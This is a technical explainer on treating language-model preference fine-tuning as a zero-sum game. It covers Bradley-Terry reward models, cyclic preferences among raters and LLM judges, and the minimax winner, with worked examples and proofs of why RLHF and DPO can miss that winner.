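# Minimax winners: preference learning as a zero-sum game, and when computing a policy needs the minimax theorem

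## Policies, pairwise preferences and two-player games

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which raters, who may be people or other models, choose between two answers to the same question, and the model is trained to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The standard method trains a second model to score answers in agreement with the raters' choices, then trains the language model to get high scores. A different approach treats the problem as a two-player zero-sum game, in which the model's answers compete with a rival's and the goal is to win as often as possible against the rival that is hardest to beat. The solution of this game is the minimax winner, a concept from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The minimax winner exists even when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that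 no set of scores can reproduce. By a theorem that John von Neumann published in 1928, it wins at least half the time against every rival.

### What preference fine-tuning adjusts

After its first round of training, a language model does little but continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with fragments about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops. Those stages also include fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, so preference fine-tuning can't explain the whole difference. Lambert thinks it mostly contributes style and tastes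 that are hard to write down as rules. It trains on whole responses, while fine-tuning on examples works word by word, and it shows the model what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

Training adjusts a policy $\pi$, which assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model answers by drawing a response at random with those probabilities, so the same question can get two different answers. If only three responses were possible, a policy for that prompt would be three numbers that add up to 1. The policy class is the set of policies available to the training procedure.

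### The preference function

The preference function $P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ when the prompt is $x$. A value of 1/2 means a tie. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers the first response. The function therefore equals 0.65 both when 65% of people always prefer $y$ and when every person prefers $y$ 65% of the time.

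One property matters for nearly everything that follows. A win for one response is a loss for the other, so

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) + P(y' \text{ beats } y \mid x) = 1.$$

This is antisymmetry, and it makes any response tie with itself at exactly 1/2.

To compare two policies, draw one response from each, ask which wins, and average over the draws:

$$P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi' \mid x) = \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} \pi(y \mid x)\,\pi'(y' \mid x)\,P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x).$$

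When there are many prompts, we also average the win rate over prompts. Suppose response $a$ beats $c$ 40% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 75% of the time. A policy that chooses between $a$ and $b$ with equal probability beats $c$ 57.5% of the time, halfway between the two. The win rate is linear in each policy, so mixing policies mixes their win rates in the same proportions.

Linearity is a modelling assumption, and people do not always judge mixtures this way. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast, where 60% of people prefer the comfortable one. Under linearity, a half-and-half mixture should beat the comfortable policy 45% of the time (the average of 50% for the comfortable policy against itself and 40% for the fast policy against it). In the example, however, a majority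 prefers the mixture to either policy alone, because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

They then tested for the effect in a user study of simulated driving. Among five basic policies, one, labelled C, was the overall winner, so under linearity no mixture should have won more than 50% against it. Yet 66% of 41 subjects preferred one mixture to C. The one-sided p-value was about 0.03, but the study tried two mixtures and the other lost badly to C, so the evidence is only suggestive. The driving mixtures also drew a new basic policy every 18 time steps, so subjects saw a blend within a single drive, whereas a rater of a language model usually sees one response, drawn once. For such single-response comparisons, the averaged win rate is the frequency with which the policy wins. It is still an assumption that this frequency measures how much people want the policy, and someone who cares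 about getting consistent answers from one day to the next might well disagree.

### Reward models and the ranking they impose

The standard route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), replaces the preference function with a reward model: a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a single number. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

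$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, as Munos and colleagues point out. Each player has one rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. Developers fit $r$ by choosing the rewards that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, and then use reinforcement learning to increase the policy's expected reward.

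They rarely let the policy chase reward without limit. The objective normally subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is the model as it stood before preference fine-tuning, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adding that this is typically the model that comes out of supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

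$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ puts weight on responses that the reference policy makes rare.

Under Bradley-Terry, one response beats another more than half the time exactly when its reward is higher. If $r(a) > r(b)$ and $r(b) > r(c)$, then $r(a) > r(c)$, so the majority preferences that a reward function can express always form a single ranking, with ties allowed. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state that assuming an underlying reward is equivalent to assuming a total order. The same is true of any rule that turns a reward difference into a probability and gives the response with the higher reward the better odds.

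### Three groups of raters

No single ranking fits the preferences in this example. Three groups of raters judge three responses to one prompt. The first group, 40% of the raters, ranks them $a, b, c$ from best to worst. The second, 35%, ranks them $b, c, a$, and the third, 25%, ranks them $c, a, b$. So 65% of raters put $a$ above $b$ (the first and third groups), 75% put $b$ above $c$ (the first and second), and 60% put $c$ above $a$ (the second and third).

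| Percentage of raters who prefer the row to the column | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 50 | 65 | 40 |
| $b$ | 35 | 50 | 75 |
| $c$ | 60 | 25 | 50 |

Each rater has a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when we combine the rankings. Munos and colleagues construct a similar cycle from three raters. A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. This table has none, since $a$ loses to $c$, $b$ loses to $a$ and $c$ loses to $b$. A reward function that agreed with the three majorities would need $r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a)$, which is impossible.

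Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these raters still produces a ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theorem that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the rewards, the fit ranks responses by Borda score, the average win rate against the responses that appear in the comparisons. If all pairs appear equally often, the scores (counting a self-comparison as a tie) are 53.3% for $b$, 51.7% for $a$ and 45% for $c$. The reward model therefore ranks $b$ first, although 65% of raters prefer $a$ to $b$.

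The fitted rewards predict that $a$ beats $b$ about 48% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ about 58% and $c$ beats $a$ about 43%. The true figures are 65%, 75% and 60%, so each prediction is about 17 points too low, and two of the three majorities are reversed. The fit only has to match each response's average win rate, and these errors leave the averages unchanged because each response gains about 17 points in one comparison and loses about 17 in the other.

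One can defend $b$ because 75% of the raters rank it first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's tendency to favour broadly acceptable answers as a known trait of the rule, and one that has critics. It is harder to defend the way the result depends on which comparisons happened to be in the data. Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence arises whenever a Bradley-Terry model cannot match the preferences exactly. In the example, if $c$ is drawn for comparison half as often as $a$ or $b$, the scores become 54% for $a$, 49% for $b$ and 44% for $c$. Now $a$ comes first, even though no rater has changed their mind. Some developers first reduce each pair to its majority verdict, which amounts to ranking responses by how many pairwise contests they win. Here each response wins one, so the method returns a three-way tie.

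### The vocabulary of games

The alternative keeps the whole table and treats it as the payoffs of a two-player game. The learner picks the policy $\pi$ to be trained, and the comparator picks a rival policy $\pi'$. The learner's payoff is the probability that $\pi$ beats $\pi'$, and the comparator's is the probability that $\pi'$ beats $\pi$.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so the payoffs add up to zero. Win probabilities add up to 1, but subtracting 1/2 from each player's payoff makes the game zero-sum. A 65–35 result then becomes +0.15 and −0.15. Subtracting the same constant from every payoff never changes which choice is better, so the two games have the same solutions. Some papers rescale from the start. Swamy and colleagues, for example, define preferences on a scale from −1 to 1, where a 65% win rate is 0.30.

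A player who always picks the same response uses a pure strategy. A mixed strategy picks at random with chosen probabilities, as a language model's policy already does. A best response is the choice that does best against a fixed opponent. If the comparator always plays $a$, the learner's best response is $c$, which has a 60% win rate. Because win rates are linear, a mixture's win rate is the weighted average of its components' win rates. Against a fixed opponent, no mixture can therefore do better than its best component, so mixing helps only when the opponent can react.

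In game terms, the response with the highest Borda score is a best response to a comparator that draws its answers from the same distribution as the comparison data. Without a KL penalty, then, the standard route also amounts to a kind of game, but against a fixed opponent.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The three-group game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. If the comparator plays $a$, the learner's best response is $c$. The comparator's best response to $c$ is $b$, the learner's best response to $b$ is $a$, and so on without end.

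The last ingredient is the question of who commits first. If the learner must announce its policy and the comparator then picks the most damaging reply, the best the learner can secure is the max-min value. If the comparator commits first and the learner replies, the learner gets the min-max value:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') \;\le\; \min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

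The player who moves second performs the inner operation. The inequality always holds because a player can't do worse by seeing the opponent's choice first. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) refer to the order of play, which matters exactly when the two values differ.

With pure strategies, the learner gains 20 points by moving second. If it commits first, it wins 40% in the worst case with $a$, 35% with $b$ and 25% with $c$, so the max-min value is 40%. If the comparator commits first, its best choice is $a$, and the learner can reply with $c$ and win 60%, which is the min-max value. When both players can mix, the two values are within 7 points of each other, because a learner that plays each response a third of the time wins at least 46.7% whatever the comparator does, and by antisymmetry a comparator using the same mixture holds the learner to at most 53.3%. Whether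 the best mixture closes the gap entirely depends on the conditions of the minimax theorem.

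## How often preferences are cyclic

Groups of raters with cyclic majority preferences are easy to invent. If such cycles are rare in real judgements, a developer has little reason to replace a reward model with a game, which needs a comparator as well as a learner. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when no pair is tied, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if there are no cycles.

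A Bradley-Terry fit may not find that reward function. In one of their examples, two labelers rank three responses $d, e, f$ and three labelers rank them $f, d, e$. The majority preferences have no cycle, and $f$ ranks first because 60% of labelers prefer it to each of the others. The fit still puts $d$ first, because every labeler prefers $d$ to $e$. So a game can improve on a standard reward model even without cycles, but a better way of choosing the scores would achieve the same result with less computation.

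### Cycles and missing winners

Researchers count two things: prompts on which the preferences contain a cycle, and prompts with no Condorcet winner. Without ties, every prompt with no winner has a cycle, but a prompt with a cycle can still have a winner. Liu and colleagues give a table of four responses in which the first beats the second 51% of the time, the second beats the third 51% and the third beats the first 54%. These three form a cycle, but the fourth beats them by 53%, 52% and 51%, so a policy that always gives the fourth doesn't lose to any other policy. The lack of a winner is therefore more serious for training than a cycle alone, because every response then loses to some other response.

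Both measures depend heavily on how many responses the judge compares. A judge that flips a fair coin for every pair would produce these rates:

| Responses compared | Triples | Chance of at least one cycle | Chance of no Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 4 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 88% | 69% |
| 8 | 56 | over 99.9% | 94% |

A cycle rate means little without the number of responses compared. The share of triples that are cyclic is easier to compare across studies, because deciding each preference by coin flip would make 25% of triples cyclic on average, however many responses there are. If there are no ties, checking triples is also enough to tell whether any cycle exists, since *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that every longer cycle includes three responses that form a cycle.

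### One verdict from several criteria

A single judge who ranks responses consistently on each criterion can still have cyclic preferences overall. Suppose the judge cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever response wins on two of the three. If accuracy ranks the responses $a, b, c$, clarity ranks them $b, c, a$ and brevity ranks them $c, a, b$, the judge prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, the same cycle as with the three groups of raters. Zhang and colleagues cite 1969 work by the psychologist Amos Tversky for the view that compressing several criteria into one verdict in this way is among the most common root causes of intransitivity. The other cause they name is inconsistency on a single criterion.

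Zhang and colleagues tested whether cycles persist when a judge considers one criterion at a time instead of compressing them all into a single verdict. They used 100 held-out prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset of chatbot requests in which each prompt has its own checklist of requirements. For each prompt, they sampled $N$ responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used a larger model, Qwen3-14B, as the judge. One version of the judge gave a single verdict on the whole checklist, while the other judged each item separately. Both versions frequently produced cycles once $N$ was large enough. Separate verdicts lowered the rates of cycles and missing winners but eliminated neither.

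That fits the idea that compression causes some of the cycles, but the two rates are not measured the same way. For the separate verdicts, they compute each rate per checklist item and then average, so a prompt with ten items, one of them cyclic, counts as a tenth of a cyclic prompt. The share of prompts with a cycle on at least one item could be higher than the share with a cycle in the overall verdict. The first share matters to anyone who wants a policy that does well on its worst criterion. Their definition of a missing winner (no response preferred to all the others) would also cover a prompt on which two good responses tie for first, and such ties seem likely on an item that both satisfy.

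Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, also found cycles on single criteria. They had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, one criterion at a time. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples were cyclic, depending on the judge. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even at these rates 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one cycle. On fluency, one judge had cycles in 67% of the documents.

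The cycles were concentrated in certain documents. If the cyclic triples of the worst judge, Mistral-Small-3.1, had occurred independently, about 90% of documents would have contained one, but only half did. On one document, 17 of its 56 triples were cyclic, slightly more than a judge choosing at random would average. Cycles typically clustered where the summaries differed only subtly in quality. Gupta and Kumar call the cycles sparse noise in one place and deny that they are random noise in another. Both descriptions fit a judge that is dependable on most documents and close to guessing on a few.

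### Near-ties and the order of presentation

Guessing produces cycles even when the judge's standards are not cyclic. Repeating the question and taking the majority answer helps little when the judge is close to guessing. If a judge favours one response 55% of the time, the majority of three queries (the number Gupta and Kumar used) favours it only 57% of the time.

Language model judges also tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. If each pair is shown in a random order, a judge that always picks the first response gives random verdicts. Showing it both orders and averaging turns those verdicts into ties. Gupta and Kumar's 40,320 calls work out at exactly three for each pair, judge and criterion, which can't be split evenly between the two orders. Zhang and colleagues average five verdicts in each order in their scoring set-up. This balances position bias and reduces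 sampling noise, but averaging can't produce a meaningful preference between two responses that are really tied.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how much ties and position matter in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took answers from 20 models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction following, and used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Both judges are old, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates. For each comparison, they called the judge twice in each order and averaged the results to get the final preference. They studied four sets of three models in detail, ranging from clearly separated to closely matched.

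With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, preferences violated transitivity on 4.0% of instructions for clearly separated models and 8.5% for closely matched ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% throughout. Not all of these violations are cycles, because Xu and colleagues treat any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and count a violation if $a$ ties with $b$, $b$ ties with $c$, and $a$ beats $c$. (*TrustJudge* (2025) uses a similar rule.) A judge with a perfectly consistent scale could produce this pattern if the differences between $a$ and $b$ and between $b$ and $c$ were each too small to register but their sum was not. When Xu and colleagues drop the tie band, which in practice leaves only strict cycles, the rates fall to 0.25% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25% to 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

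The collapse for GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't show that it is a good judge. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the responses swapped places. Averaging the two orders pushed its preferences towards 50%, and the tie band had turned these near-even preferences into violations. Xu and colleagues suspect that fixed biases, such as a bias towards longer answers, then determined which response was preferred. A fixed bias gives a consistent ranking, so a judge can have a low cycle rate even if it ranks responses by the wrong criterion.

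GPT-4-Turbo's results on the closely matched models are more informative. It violated transitivity on 68 instructions, and on 67 of them at least one verdict flipped when the responses were swapped. It violated transitivity on only one of the 217 instructions where no verdict flipped. Of its 23 strict cycles, 22 were on instructions where a verdict flipped. Adding a checklist to the prompt, while still asking for one verdict, left the number of strict cycles at 23. Asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts less sensitive to order but raised the number of strict cycles to 47, nearly all of them still on instructions where a verdict flipped.

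Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias and the judge's own shifting criteria both contribute, but the evidence for shifting criteria comes from very few cases. The judge may have a real preference even when its verdict flips after the order is swapped, because a larger position bias can mask a small preference. Averaging over both orders is meant to recover that preference. The counts show that nearly all the cycles involve at least one comparison that was close for this judge.

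Close comparisons also limit the harm a cycle can do. If every majority in a cycle is 52 to 48, a policy that always gives the same response wins at least 48% of the time against any of the others. The minimax winner guarantees 50%, so switching to it raises the worst-case win rate by at most two points. In the three-group example, the best single response won only 40% in the worst case. The size of the majorities therefore matters as much as the number of cycles, but a count of cyclic prompts doesn't measure it.

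Cycles mostly disappear when whole models are compared rather than single answers. Averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models. When they called the judge only once per comparison, with the answers in random order, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. Even the balanced results did not fit Bradley-Terry exactly. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Because of misfits like this, a ranking by win rate against one fixed baseline depends on the baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

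### Telling a stable cycle from an accident

A count of cycles from one run can't separate noise from a stable circular preference. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give two extreme examples in *Can LLMs Rank?*. A judge that invents a new random ranking on every run never produces a cycle, although its verdicts are worthless, while one that returns the same cycle every time is intransitive but completely repeatable. They also compared three models on cases from homelessness services and emergency-room triage. The Llama model always had the fewest cycles within a run, while the Qwen model's rankings agreed best from one run to the next.

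Collecting fresh verdicts on the triples that came out cyclic would show whether they cycle again in the same direction. If the three responses in a triple are tied, this happens by chance one time in eight. A much higher rate would be good evidence of a real cycle, provided each pair is shown equally often in both orders.

Whether cycles are accidental or stable affects what a developer should do with the data. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes using cycles to find unreliable judgements and filter them out before training. Its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists and that cycles come mainly from random error, but the paper notes that real judges can depart from this noise model when responses excel on different criteria. If the cycles are accidental, filtering is the simpler remedy, and the game formulation mostly protects against noise. Filtering out stable cycles, however,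 discards real preferences. Xu and colleagues' counts suggest that repetition of one judge's verdicts is weak evidence that cycles are stable, so the case for a game has to rest on cycles with stronger evidence of stability.

### Panels of human raters

These measurements all use model judges. For human raters, Liu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that cycles should be nearly universal. They assume that each of $m$ labelers, with $m$ at least 3, holds a strict ranking of $n$ responses, so no individual is ever inconsistent. The labelers draw their rankings independently from a common distribution. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, the Luce model, each response $i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$, and a labeler fills the ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights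 must stay between two fixed positive bounds as $n$ grows. Then

$$\Pr(\text{some majority cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that, in the Luce version, depend on the number of labelers and the bounds. The chance of a Condorcet winner also goes to zero, but much more slowly. Up to logarithmic factors it shrinks like $n^{1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$, which is $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three labelers and $1/n$ for any even number. With three labelers, it takes roughly four times as many responses to halve the chance of a winner. For just three responses, a simulation that drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random gave a cycle about 6% of the time.

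The bounds on the weights force each response's chance of being a labeler's first choice towards zero as $n$ grows. This rules out prompts with one plainly correct answer that most people rank first.

Under the Luce model, a labeler drawn at random from the population puts response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward $\log \lambda_i$, so the population's preferences have no cycles. Cycles appear in small panels because a panel's majority often differs from the population's, especially when two responses have similar weights. These cycles are real if the developer wants to satisfy the panel itself, but they are sampling error if the panel is a sample of the public. In that case, more labelers would remove them for a fixed set of responses with different weights.

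Real populations could be more cyclic than this model allows. The Luce model gives every labeler the same weights, so it leaves out groups with opposed tastes, like the three groups of raters, whose cycle persists however many people one asks. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as a real-world example of cyclic preferences. To find out how common such cycles are for chatbot responses, researchers would have to take a few responses and ask enough raters about every pair to tell a 52% majority from a tie.

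## The minimax winner

The minimax winner is the policy whose win rate against its worst comparator is as high as possible:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

The minimax winner is the learner's best choice when the learner must commit first. For now, suppose there is one prompt with a finite list of responses, and both players can assign any probabilities to those responses. A policy that wins at least half the time on every prompt also wins at least half the time on average across prompts, so a developer can solve the game one prompt at a time, provided the choice on one prompt doesn't restrict the choice on another.

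### The worst-case comparator

A policy's worst-case comparator is the rival against which it has the lowest win rate. This rival need not do well against other policies. In the three-group example, the worst-case comparator for a policy that always answers $a$ is one that always answers $c$, although $c$ loses to $b$ by 75 to 25.

Finding the worst comparator is easy once the learner's policy is fixed. A policy that plays each of the three responses a third of the time wins 48.3% against $a$, 46.7% against $b$ and 55% against $c$. Since mixing can't help against a fixed opponent, no comparator does more damage than one that always answers $b$. In general,

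$$\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi') = \min_{y'} \sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \text{ beats } y'),$$

and we only have to check single responses instead of infinitely many policies. The shortcut depends on the learner having committed already. A comparator that had to commit first would need to mix too.

### From voting theory to search engines

Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in a 1965 paper on combining rankings, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name maximal lotteries. A lottery here is a random choice among candidates, and it is maximal if no other lottery beats it in expected votes.

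Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, arrived at the same solution through work on search engines. A search engine can blend two rankings of the same documents and see which ranking's results a user clicks. The clicks indicate which ranking won, but not how good either one is. Most earlier algorithms for learning from such contests assumed that one option beats all the others. The paper dropped that assumption and called its solution the von Neumann winner. Swamy and colleagues later applied it to RLHF and chose the name minimax winner because it comes from older work in social choice theory. The name can mislead, because voting theorists also use "minimax" for a rule that picks the single candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. In the three-group example, that rule picks $a$, which still loses to $c$ by 60 to 40.

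### Solving the three-group example

In this example, $a$ beats $b$ 65% of the time, $b$ beats $c$ 75% and $c$ beats $a$ 60%. The minimax theorem guarantees that some policy wins at least half the time against every response. By antisymmetry, such a policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself. This win rate is a weighted average of its win rates against the responses it uses. None of those is below half, so they must all equal half.

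This gives equations for the probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$, if the policy uses all three responses. Against $a$, response $b$ falls 15 points short of half and $c$ exceeds half by 10 points, so these must cancel:

$$15\,p_b = 10\,p_c, \qquad 15\,p_a = 25\,p_c, \qquad 10\,p_a = 25\,p_b.$$

The second equation does the same for comparator $b$, and the third for comparator $c$. With the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is $p_a = 0.5$, $p_b = 0.2$ and $p_c = 0.3$. Its win rates are

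$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against } a:&\quad 0.5(0.50) + 0.2(0.35) + 0.3(0.60) = 0.50,\\
\text{against } b:&\quad 0.5(0.65) + 0.2(0.50) + 0.3(0.25) = 0.50,\\
\text{against } c:&\quad 0.5(0.40) + 0.2(0.75) + 0.3(0.50) = 0.50.
\end{aligned}$$

The same calculation works for any cycle of three. Each response gets a weight proportional to the margin between the other two, here 25 for $a$, 10 for $b$ and 15 for $c$. Liu and colleagues note that the solution is unique in this case.

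If $b$'s win rate against $c$ rises from 75% to 85%, the weights become 35, 10 and 15, and $b$'s probability, oddly, falls from 20% to about 17%. The policy includes $b$ to stop the comparator from profiting by playing $c$, and when $b$ beats $c$ more often, less of it is enough. The ratio of $b$ to $c$ stays at two to three, so $c$'s probability falls in the same proportion, and $a$ gains what both lose.

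| Learner's policy | Win rate against $a$ | Against $b$ | Against $c$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a$ | 50% | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| Always $b$ | 35% | 50% | 75% | 35% |
| One third each | 48.3% | 46.7% | 55% | 46.7% |
| A random rater's favourite (40% $a$, 35% $b$, 25% $c$) | 47.3% | 49.8% | 54.8% | 47.3% |
| Minimax winner (50% $a$, 20% $b$, 30% $c$) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If every pair is compared equally often, $b$ has the highest average win rate (55% against the other two), so RLHF without a KL penalty produces the policy that always answers $b$. That policy wins only 35% of the time against its strongest opponent. The minimax winner gives $b$ less often than it gives either of the other answers.

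### The linear program

With more responses, the same problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } & v \\
\text{subject to } & \sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \text{ beats } y') \ge v \quad \text{for every response } y',\\
& \sum_y \pi(y) = 1, \qquad \pi(y) \ge 0 \text{ for every } y.
\end{aligned}$$

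The variable $v$ is the guaranteed win rate. Each response has one constraint, because it is enough to compare against single responses. Since the best $v$ is 1/2, we can also set $v = 1/2$ and look for any probabilities that satisfy the constraints. Dudík and colleagues define the von Neumann winner this way.

For a hundred responses, the program needs 4,950 pairwise win rates, and a computer can solve it almost instantly. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, so developers can solve the program only for a short list of sampled responses and need iterative methods such as self-play for whole models.

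When the policy class is restricted, doing better on one prompt may mean doing worse on another. Dudík and colleagues therefore treat each whole policy as a single option. Their table has a row and a column for every policy in the class, and each entry is a win rate averaged over prompts. The solution is a probability distribution over policies, and we draw one policy from it and follow that policy. The program has the same form, but its size now depends on the number of policies, which is usually enormous.

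A minimax winner could spread its probability over many options, but this seems to be rare. Dudík and colleagues solved over a million games between search-ranking methods, using simulated clicks. In the vast majority, the winner used one or three options, and it never used more than five. Without ties, it can't use exactly two. If it used only $y$ and $z$, and $y$ beat $z$, it would win less than half the time against a comparator that always played $y$. Search rankers are very different from chatbot responses, so these counts are only a rough guide.

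### Why RLHF and DPO can miss it

Swamy and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.4 that, for some preference function and reference policy, neither RLHF nor direct preference optimisation (DPO) returns the minimax winner. DPO trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

In their example, $a$ beats $b$ 70% of the time, $b$ always beats $c$, and $c$ always beats $a$. The margins are 20, 50 and 50 points, so the minimax winner plays $a$ and $b$ with probability 5/12 each and $c$ with probability 1/6. The reference policy plays all three equally often. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$, the best policy for a reward function $r$ is

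$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

When the reference policy is uniform, a response with a higher reward gets a higher probability, and equal probabilities require equal rewards. To produce the minimax winner, the reward model would have to give $a$ and $b$ equal rewards and $c$ a lower one.

The proof assumes rewards of 0 for $a$, 1 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. Then $a$ and $c$ get the same probability whatever the value of $\tau$, but the minimax winner plays $a$ two and a half times as often as $c$. The assumed rewards are a simplification. An actual Bradley-Terry fit to balanced comparisons gives about −0.42 for $a$, 0.42 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. RLHF then plays $c$ more often than $a$, so the conclusion survives with a larger error. (Swamy and colleagues call $b$ the Copeland winner, a name that usually means the option that wins the most contests. Here each response wins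 one, and their formula in fact computes the Borda ranking.)

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry formula with $\tau \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ in place of an explicit reward $r(y)$. Swamy and colleagues show that the uniform reference policy always fits the comparisons better than the minimax winner, so DPO would never produce the latter. The minimax winner makes $b$ more likely than $c$, which fits $b$'s certain win over $c$. It also makes $a$ more likely than $c$ by the same factor, which contradicts $c$'s certain win over $a$. The mismatch raises DPO's logarithmic loss by more than the match lowers it.

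The theorem shows that such cases exist, but a reference policy with suitable biases could make the two solutions coincide by accident. The problem is general when the KL penalty is weak, because RLHF then puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Unless responses tie exactly for the highest reward, RLHF misses any minimax winner that randomizes over several responses.

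### When one response beats all the others

If there is a Condorcet winner, the minimax winner always gives that response. A policy that sometimes gave another response would win less than half the time against one that always gave the Condorcet winner, because it would tie when their responses matched and lose more than half the time otherwise. Conversely, if no two responses tie, a single response that wins at least half the time against every other response must beat them all. So without ties, the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, as Liu and colleagues prove.

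RLHF agrees with the minimax winner here if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty is negligible. Otherwise RLHF can go wrong, as in the example with five labelers, where the reward model ranked $d$ first. The minimax winner always gives the Condorcet winner, which is $f$ in that example.

Liu and colleagues extend the result to groups of responses. The minimax winner uses only responses from the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it, though it may leave out some members. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, and the winner plays three of them with equal probability. It never plays the fourth, even though that response beats one of the other three by two to one.

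Mixing, which they present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when no Condorcet winner exists. If 51% of raters prefer one response to each of the alternatives, the minimax winner always gives that response, whatever the other 49% prefer.

### What social choice theory says in its favour

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by the principles it satisfies. One such principle is Condorcet consistency, which requires the rule to pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, and the Borda ranking does not satisfy it.

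Another principle, independence of clones, is that adding a copy of a response should not affect the chances of the others. If we add a copy of $b$ to the three-group example, $a$'s average win rate against the other responses rises to 56.7%, because it now beats two versions of $b$, while $b$'s falls to 53.3%. A reward model fitted to balanced comparisons would then rank $a$ first instead of $b$. The minimax winner still plays $a$ half the time and $c$ 30% of the time, and it can split the remaining 20% between the two copies of $b$ in any way. This matters for language models because many of the responses they sample are close paraphrases of each other.

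Under the third principle, population consistency, a policy that is a minimax winner for each of two groups of raters is also one for the combined group. This holds because its win rate against any other policy in the combined group is a weighted average of its win rates in the two groups, which are both at least 50%. Swamy and colleagues point out that this is useful when developers reuse preference datasets.

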